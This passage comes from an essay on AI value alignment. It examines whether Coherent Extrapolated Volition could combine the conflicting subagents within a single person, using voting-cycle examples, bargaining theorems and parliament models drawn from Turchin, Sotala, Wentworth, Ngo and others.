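Alexey Turchin, a writer on AI risk, went further than Armstrong in April 2019. He argued that human values are useful descriptions of behaviour and do not exist as objects that an AI could find. His article lists Sotala's sequence among several theories of subpersonalities, which are only part of what it draws on. He compares a person to a mountain with several summits, which a map might show as one, two or three mountains depending on its resolution. He also doubts that people's statements, private thoughts, emotions, actions and brain activity would all reveal the same values. Someone who badly wants cake and is equally determined to diet may do nothing,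 so an observer watching their actions would see neither wish.

Turchin also draws on social psychology. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man who appeared to need help. About 10 percent of those in a great hurry stopped, compared with 63 percent of those with time to spare. Such results show that stated values predict behaviour poorly. They count less against CEV, which is based on what people would want on reflection, not on what they do under pressure. A student who rushed past and was later ashamed of it is in much the same position as Fred.

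Even if values are only descriptions, some things should hold under every description. The number of mountains depends on the map, but every map should show the summit as higher than the valley. Turchin accepts that descriptions of values are not arbitrary and that some levels of description fit better than others. One of his readers replied that an AI could still know that, at almost any moment, almost nobody wants to be injured or to lose someone they love. An AI that acted only on wishes like these wouldn't need a complete list of anyone's values. Turchin's argument is stronger against an AI that tries to work out the rest of a person's values.

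### Merging the parts of one person

CEV already has to combine the wishes of billions of people, so its defenders can say it could combine a person's subagents in the same way. Yudkowsky's rule requires only that the parties agree, and in principle it matters little whether they are separate people or parts of one person.

Two LessWrong commenters discussed this idea using the example of "CEV(Dave)", the extrapolated volition of one of them, Dave. The other commenter had pointed out that CEV of a group could be abhorrent to a member whose values differ from everyone else's, so each member should prefer CEV of themselves alone. Dave replied that the same reasoning applies inside him. If Dave is a group, each part of him should want the AI to leave out most of the other parts. A part might even prefer CEV of humanity to CEV of Dave, if its values are more widely shared among humanity than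 among Dave's other parts.

The other commenter answered that he had already decided which parts of his brain he endorsed as himself. Dave could not say the same. Different coalitions of parts spoke for him at different times, and they kept each other's promises mainly to protect their credibility. He doubted that this cooperation would survive an offer to impose one coalition's values on the whole world. He thought anything without internal conflict would be too simple to count as a human being.

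The parts may not need a truce, though, if an AI combines their wishes and acts only where they agree. Almost every part of Dave presumably wants him to stay alive, so every method of counting would give the same result. Where the parts disagree, the comparison with a population has three problems.

Subagents are harder to count than people, who have separate bodies. Eric has a planning subagent and three protectors, so the protectors would win a simple vote three to one. But all three protectors grew out of one childhood lesson, that disagreeing is unsafe. If the AI counts that belief as a single part, the vote is tied. Sotala's model does not determine which count is right, and moridinamael adds that minds continually create new subagents while old ones weaken.

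People usually survive learning that they were wrong, but according to moridinamael, some subagents vanish as soon as a person sees the belief behind them for what it is. It is unclear whether the AI should consult such a part before or after showing it the truth. Moridinamael refuses to let the AI delete every part that true information would dissolve, because this might destroy people's sense of meaning. Turchin warns that subpersonalities tend to play whatever roles a theory expects of them, so a different method might find different parts. Many subagents are too simple to extrapolate separately. Eric could learn more and think longer, but it is hard to say what either would mean for a habit of checking the phone.

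Equal weight is a natural starting point between people, and anyone who departs from it owes the others a reason. It is less natural between the parts of one person, since few people think that a phone habit deserves as much say as a lifelong friendship. One LessWrong writer compared unconscious desires to wildfires, which foresters manage with controlled burns to prevent worse fires rather than out of fairness to the fire. Weighting subagents by their existing strength is no better, because that strength reflects evolution and culture and changes with the situation.

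moridinamael proposes letting the subagents judge each other. The AI would ask how every other subagent Y would feel if subagent A got what it wanted, and add up the answers:

score(A) = Σ w(Y) · r(Y, A)

Here r(Y, A) is positive if Y would feel good about A and negative if Y would feel bad about it, and w(Y) is a weight, perhaps based on how much suffering is involved. The AI might then ignore parts with very low scores. This would silence an inner tyrant, but moridinamael worries that it could also throw out sex, ambition and competitiveness, which many other parts dislike. As before, splitting one fear into three protectors triples its influence over every score, and somebody still has to choose the weights.

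CEV also faces a version of the weighting problem between people, since Yudkowsky would let a strong, clear preference outweigh a weaker one with more supporters. But in that case, the number of people is at least known from the start.

### Counting one person as one agent

The remaining reply is that an AI should not divide people up at all. It came up in a LessWrong argument over whether the term CEV can apply to one person. One participant wanted to keep the term for groups and call the individual version "personal extrapolated volition", since one person is ordinarily considered one agent and it seemed odd to base terminology on a disputed theory that people are really many. Another thought it arbitrary to require two people when a single person is not a perfectly unified agent either. Writers have still applied the term to individuals. The LessWrong post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably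 not that bad* uses it for what one man would do with the world if he had everything he wanted and could make himself wiser. Yudkowsky also applied the idea of coherence to a single extrapolated human in his 2008 comment.

Treating each person as one agent does solve a problem that Dave's view creates. If the AI pooled subagents without regard to whose they were, people with more fragmented minds might get more influence over the future. A person could even gain influence by becoming more divided. Giving each person one share prevents this without assuming that minds are unified, just as a country can have one vote at an international meeting however divided its citizens are.

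The country still has to decide how to vote, and an AI that gives Eric one share likewise needs a method for working out what that share supports. The ordinary view of persons does not supply one. Armstrong's second program runs on a single robot, and we can't tell from counting the robot once whether it wants the music.

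## Whether reflection would bring the parts into agreement

An AI following CEV would extrapolate a person's parts before combining them, and parts that disagree now might agree once they knew more.

Nora can stay home (H), take a job in another city (C) or travel for a year (T). She has three parts with equal weight. Her cautious part ranks the options H, C, T, her ambitious part C, T, H, and her restless part T, H, C. If the parts vote on the options two at a time, H beats C, C beats T and T beats H, each by two votes to one. Every option loses to one of the others, so none wins overall.

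Two of the parts hold false beliefs. The ambitious part thinks that staying home would end Nora's career, but her employer is about to promote her. The restless part thinks the new job would keep her at a desk, but it includes three months abroad every year. Learning the truth would change their rankings:

| Part | Ranking now | Ranking once corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | H, C, T | H, C, T |
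| Ambitious | C, T, H | C, H, T |
| Restless | T, H, C | T, C, H |

If the AI corrects only the ambitious part, H beats both other options and Nora stays home. If it corrects only the restless part, C beats both and she takes the job in the new city. If it corrects both, C wins in either order. But if it stops as soon as one option beats the other two, the result depends on which part it corrects first.

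This favours CEV to the extent that inner conflicts rest on false beliefs. Integration would remove the mistakes behind Nora's deadlock, and the order would matter only if the AI stopped too soon. But her parts still wouldn't agree. Each keeps its old favourite, the three disagree about how to rank every pair of options, and C wins because of the voting rule.

Now suppose that no part is mistaken and they only have different priorities. More facts would not remove the circle. The AI could force a result by comparing two options and then comparing the winner with the third, but the final winner would depend on which pair it compared first. If it started with H and C, T would win. If it started with C and T, H would win, and if it started with T and H, C would win.

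Majority voting is a simplification that Sotala does not endorse. *The parliamentary model as the correct ethical model* (Sotala 2017) describes how he thought about having children. One part of his mind wanted children very strongly, while several found the idea a little iffy. Because the others had only weak or mixed feelings, they agreed in return for that part's support on other issues. Nora's parts might make a similar deal if one of them cared much more than the rest. But an AI that predicted the deal would need to compare how strongly different parts care, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

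### Bargaining between parts with different beliefs

The order of learning and bargaining can matter too. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the exact form of the theorem that Kulveit cites. After making observations o, a machine with a Pareto optimal policy chooses the action a that maximises

Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ(o) · Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o, a]

Here wᵢ is player i's starting weight, Pᵢ(o) is the probability player i gave to those observations, given the machine's earlier actions, and the last term is the utility player i expects from action a.

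An example shows why players might agree to lose influence if they predict badly. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, while Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Both would rather bet the whole cake on who is right than share it, because each expects 27 from the bet and only 20 from sharing.

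Suppose Eric's planning subagent and his first protector make such a bargain with equal weights, and Eric then starts refusing requests. The planning subagent gives each refusal a 90 percent chance of going calmly, and the protector gives it 10 percent. After two calm refusals, treated as independent, the planning subagent has 81 times the protector's weight, which leaves the protector with about 1 percent of the total. If the AI had shown the protector before the bargain that refusing is safe, both would have made the same predictions and their weights would have stayed equal.

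CEV extrapolates people before any search for agreement, which seems to favour informing the parts first. Critch assumes that the players know one another's beliefs and don't want to change their own, so the theorem describes parts that bargain while staying divided. The theorem also doesn't fix the starting weights, and a policy that serves one player and ignores the other can be Pareto optimal. A person whose mind worked roughly like this might experience the shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question, so feeling that reflection has settled something is weak evidence that the parts now agree.

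### Path dependence

Nora had only two beliefs to correct, but an extrapolated person would meet a vast number of facts, arguments and experiences, and each could change how they responded to the next. A commenter called Marcello raised this objection to Yudkowsky in 2008, arguing that someone's mood when they hear an argument may influence whether they trust it, so small accidents could lead to very different values. In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked why anyone should expect the many desires evolution gave people to become coherent at all. Dai later argued that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so an AI could not learn one complete set of values by watching them live through simulated lives.

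The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has examined idealization proposals as theories of value, contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips sits in one place in its program. Its designers could make it smarter and check that the goal had not changed, but people have no single place where their goals could be checked. Suppose a woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that a novel would turn her into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Reading it might be part of becoming better informed, or it might be a kind of brainwashing. She would approve of the change afterwards in either case, so her approval can't show which it was.

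Carlsmith also doubts that information can resolve conflicts between things people want for their own sake. If someone can't decide which to choose based on what they know now about the world, knowing everything about it won't help. This is Nora's situation when none of her parts is mistaken. The AI could ask her how she would like to reflect, but she may be torn about that too. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to choose one using the best procedure.

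Yudkowsky answered Marcello with his rule that the AI should act only where wishes cohere. For Nora, the AI could try the corrections in every order, vary when it stopped, and act only on conclusions that never changed. It would leave the choice between home and the new job to her, but it could still protect her from losing everyone she loves, which presumably all her parts would rank last. Critics doubt that people's wishes cohere on much of substance, and nobody has good enough evidence to settle how much they do. Even Carlsmith expects some agreement, since none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats.

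Other defenders accept that reflection could end in many places but think that most of them would be good. One defender imagines a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, living together comfortably and forever, who tell an AI what to do once a large supermajority agrees on a plan. Small changes to the setup could lead to different futures, but the defender would be happy with one picked at random. That is reasonable if nearly all the end points are good by the person's present standards. But the altruist could end up as an egoist, which she would now regard as a disaster. To prevent that, the AI would need grounds for ruling out the novel, and it couldn't get them from the version of her that had read it.

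Extrapolating only moderately might avoid the strangest results. One commenter suggests that someone twice as smart, with ten times as much time to think and ten times as much information, would probably move in a fairly consistent direction, even if unlimited thinking had no single end point. But the order mattered for Nora because the process stopped early. A moderate extrapolation should therefore at least correct the factual errors that bear on a choice before it counts any votes.

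Another defender challenged a critic of CEV to hand over all the money in their bank account, since they apparently had no coherent preferences. The defender's argument was that people already balance conflicting desires every day, so extrapolation should give a result at least as coherent as they are now. The critic replied that the wish to keep the money came from their present, unreflective self, not an idealized one. The defender is probably right that a single line of reflection would produce some result. But one extrapolated Nora could live sensibly at home and another just as sensibly in the new city, so the AI would still have two answers.

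### Ideal advisors and a parliament of selves

Philosophers have raised similar problems for ideal advisor theories. David Sobel made four objections in 1994, and crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser considered on LessWrong whether these objections also apply to the extrapolated volition of one person.

The objection closest to the subagent problem is that fully informed versions of a person from different times may give conflicting advice, because the person's outlook changes. Picking one version seems arbitrary. Sobel also thinks that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil their judgement of another. An advisor might therefore live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the advisor insane. Finally, an advisor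 used to near-perfection might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as someone might think death better than living with severe brain damage.

crazy88 and Muehlhauser reply with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate versions of the person from different starting times and along different paths, then appoint some of them as delegates who vote and trade. This gives the AI a way to combine conflicting voices, and no delegate has to live every life. They admit that the worry about being better off dead remains. No delegate could properly compare all possible lives, and if most paths led to insanity, picking delegates at random could produce a vote by the mad. They think CEV may survive such flaws because it needs only a reasonably accurate picture of what people value, while a definition of a person's good has to be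 right in every case.

Yudkowsky commented under their post that he liked Bostrom's parliament more as a procedure for combining several possible volitions, "even within a single person", than as an ultimate theory of ethics. He also warned that adding knowledge to an accurate model of a messy human mind and running it forward would not be enough to produce a coherent utility function. He therefore saw division within a person as a hard design problem for CEV.

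Delegates in a parliament can reach decisions while they remain divided, but those decisions depend on who gets a seat. It is also unclear how good the delegates' bargains would be. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) discusses a related approach for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets bargaining resources in proportion to its probability. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a technical account of this approach in 2019 and tentatively judged it inferior to the leading alternative.

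### Whether bargaining makes a mind one agent

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued both that a divided system can stay divided and that it has a reason to unify. *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom one for pepperoni. No ordinary utility function fits this pattern, but Wentworth thought nobody could exploit the agent, because its preferences never run in a circle. A committee can reproduce any such preferences, including ones that depend on the agent's history, if each member has a utility function and all of them must agree to a change. Wentworth suggested that human behaviour roughly fits this model. One commenter added that real minds don't need unanimity, but that some subagents are strong enough to block a decision, as Sotala's protectors are.

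If Nora's parts formed a committee like this, she would keep doing whatever she was already doing. If she were at home, her cautious part would veto any change, and if she were travelling, her restless part would do so. Correcting the two false beliefs would make no difference, because each part's first choice would stay the same. But majority voting on the same corrected rankings would send her to the new job. Learning the facts therefore does not determine Nora's volition until someone has chosen a rule for combining her parts' rankings.

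Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later convinced Wentworth that such committees have a reason to change. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) gives the example of John and David, who have to share a pizza and can sometimes trade it for another. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they can expect as much anchovy as before, but more pepperoni and less mushroom, so both gain. Once they have made every useful contract like this, they act like a single agent with one utility function.

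This is a good argument that divided minds could come to *act* as one, but John and David still have their own tastes, and the utility function they end up with depends on how they bargain. According to the post, bargaining could also break down, and parties with different beliefs might not find terms that suit them both. Bargaining doesn't help Nora, because no exchange would be welcome to all three of her parts. By the post's definitions, she already counts as a single agent who is indifferent between home, the job and travel, which is hardly a useful account of what she wants. Many of Sotala's subagents, such as the phone habit, are also too simple to make contracts.

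Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, prefers a theory in which the parts stay distinct. His *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with each other and with a drive to make the goals more systematic. Learning can force goals to change, as when a medieval believer who mainly wants their soul to reach heaven learns that souls don't exist and must drop or adapt that goal. Ngo thinks the outcome depends heavily on where the agent starts, because even simple subagents can gain influence early and keep it, as his childhood goals have. If he is right, greater intelligence would not remove this dependence.

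In 2025, Ngo developed the theory by asking how subagents could trust each other. If Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, the merged agent may give all the cake to one of them, and both have a reason to lie about what they want. Ngo prefers procedures that give neither side a reason to lie, such as having one person cut the cake and the other choose. He would settle disagreements over values by voting, since no later fact can show which value was right, and he favours picking one voter's choice at random. Correcting Nora's beliefs would then not directly change the vote. But C would become the second choice of both her cautious part and her restless part, so they might agree to vote for it.

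Wei Dai questioned whether trust was such an obstacle, since two AIs could jointly build a successor and check that it ran the agreed program. Ngo replied that this works only when their goals are written out explicitly, so it cannot work for human subagents. Dai was more worried that agents with simple, explicit goals would merge most easily, which might put pressure on others, including humans, to simplify their goals before they understood them. CEV could create the same problem inside a person if it made the parts bargain before they had finished reflecting. Ngo hopes that agents would cooperate to resist this pressure, because few want their goals simplified, but he describes the theory as vague and tentative. The theory explains how parts might bargain well, but it gives no reason to expect them to merge.

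### Running CEV as a negotiation

Sotala's view of ethics as negotiation need not conflict with CEV, because a negotiation can produce clear answers to the questions the AI acts on. Bostrom proposed his parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. Sotala leans towards thinking that the parliament itself is the correct theory, because the brain seems to contain several systems for valuing things. An AI could run CEV as such a parliament, with seats for a person's extrapolated subagents as well as for different versions of the whole person.

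Sotala's own experience shows how this could go wrong. He once had a strong utilitarian faction in his mind that tried to force its will on the others, and he felt much better after they overthrew it. A reader with a similar faction knew what it wanted but could hardly tell what the other parts wanted, because the utilitarian one was used to putting its wishes into words. An AI that relied on what either person said at the time might have given the utilitarian faction most of the influence. Sotala recovered partly by asking himself what he felt like doing in the next five seconds, instead of what he ought to do with the next year. He found that small changes in the question could change the answer a lot, so an AI would have to try many ways of asking.

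The larger conflict is that Sotala's subagents never stop negotiating, while crazy88 and Muehlhauser cite a reading of CEV in which the AI extrapolates people's volition once and then acts on it. The AI could then hold a person to a bargain their parts would later want to revise. This conflict matters much less if CEV provides only the emergency first aid Yudkowsky suggested. In that case, Nora could take the job and her restless part could still reopen the question a year later.
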